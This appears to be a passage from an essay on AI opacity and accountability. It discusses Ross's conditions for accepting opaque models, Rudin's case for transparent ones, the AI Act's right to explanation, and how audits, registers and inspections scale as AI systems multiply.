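The philosopher Ross (2022) argues in *AI and the expert* that opaque AI is sometimes acceptable in important decisions. Patients rely on doctors whose reasoning they can't follow, and families leave their homes when a forecaster they have never met predicts a hurricane. In her view, people want transparency mainly as evidence of trustworthiness, so it isn't essential when other evidence is available. She adds that refusing to use an accurate system can also do harm, for example by giving people less warning of extreme weather.

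Ross adapts her conditions from the philosopher John Hardwig, who wrote in 1985 about when a layperson should defer to an expert. She would allow an opaque model only if:

1. neither people nor transparent models have done the task on the scale required
2. no transparent model could practically do it
3. nobody can explain the opaque model satisfactorily in the time available.

Ross's conditions are stricter than her conclusion might suggest, and she concedes that many existing uses may fail them. COMPAS fails at least two, because Rudin's rules perform about as well and much of COMPAS's opacity comes from secrecy. Ross accepts opacity only when people cannot explain a system, not when they are unwilling to make the effort.

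Ross and Rudin would both prefer a transparent model that works equally well, but they differ on how often one will be available. Ross quotes Rudin as saying that she had not yet come across a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box, though she allowed that one might exist.

The comparison with experts has a weakness, though. A doctor's reasoning may be opaque to the patient, but other doctors can follow it and question it, and they can train her or take away her licence. Nobody can follow the reasoning of a large neural network in the same way. The institutions Ross relies on to verify expertise depend partly on experts being able to understand one another.

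When regulators don't understand how a system reaches its conclusions, they have to judge it by its results, and good average results can hide serious failures. Suppose a diagnostic system sees 10,000 patients, 200 of whom have a rare condition. If it is right about 97% of the other patients but only half of the 200, its overall accuracy is still 96%. A doctor who could follow the system's reasoning might notice the fault after a few cases, but a tester who sees only results would have to check the patients with the rare condition separately.

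A model used in a thousand hospitals would make the same mistake in all of them, while a thousand doctors make different ones. An update can also change a system's abilities overnight, which rarely happens to a doctor. The argument for accepting opacity is strongest where results soon show whether the system was right, as in weather forecasting. It is much weaker where they don't, as in hiring, because an employer never learns how well the applicants it rejected would have done the job.

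### The right to explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation makes a decision about them based on the output of a high-risk AI system, other than one used in critical infrastructure. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must then clearly explain the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision.

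A bank might tell a customer, for instance, that its program gave her application a score of 480, that the bank normally requires 520, that two missed payments lowered the score most, and that an employee approved the refusal. She could then show that one of the payments was on time. The bank can provide this information without explaining every weight in the model. The statement about the missed payments is exact if the program is a short list of rules, but it is an estimate if the program is a large neural network, which is why Rudin objects to explanations of this kind.

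The AI Act's list of high-risk uses includes the pricing of life and health insurance but not car insurance, so a driver who gets an inexplicably high quote can't rely on Article 86. The article also applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Like registration, the right is delayed because it depends on which systems count as high-risk, and the rules that determine this don't apply until December 2027.

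EU data protection law already gives people a related right when a decision about them is fully automated. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a complex formula alone would not be enough. If the company claims a trade secret, a court or regulator has to weigh that claim against her rights.

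An explanation takes work only when somebody asks for it. If each takes 20 minutes, 500 a year would take 167 hours, and 5,000 would take about one employee's working year. The organisations that use the systems would do this work. But a single explanation rarely reveals discrimination, because a rejected applicant can't see how the bank treated similar people. In Bostrom and Yudkowsky's mortgage example, it took a test with ten equally qualified applicants to reveal the discrimination.

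### Which responses scale?

The table uses the earlier invented example of ten models and five developers, on the assumption that the share of decisions people contest stays the same as the number of systems grows.

| Response | Duty attached to | With 1,000 systems | With 10,000 systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly audit of the developer | Developer | 5 | 5 |
| Documentation and training summary | Model | 10 | 10 |
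| Register entry | System | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Explanation to the person affected | Contested decision | 500 | 5,000 |
| Thorough review by an inspector | System | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Developer audits and model documents scale well because their number stays the same as systems multiply, unless the new systems come with new models from new developers. Register entries, identifiers and logs also scale because software can process most of them, although people still have to investigate whatever looks wrong. Incident reports and explanations increase with the number of failures and complaints, which is manageable if both are rare.

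Thorough reviews of individual uses don't scale. If each review takes three days and an inspector works 220 days a year, reviewing 1,000 systems a year would take about 14 inspectors, and reviewing 10,000 would take about 136. Rudin's rule could shorten reviews by replacing some opaque systems with ones that are easier to check. Otherwise, regulators would have to limit full reviews to the uses that could do the most harm, using registers and incident reports to find them.
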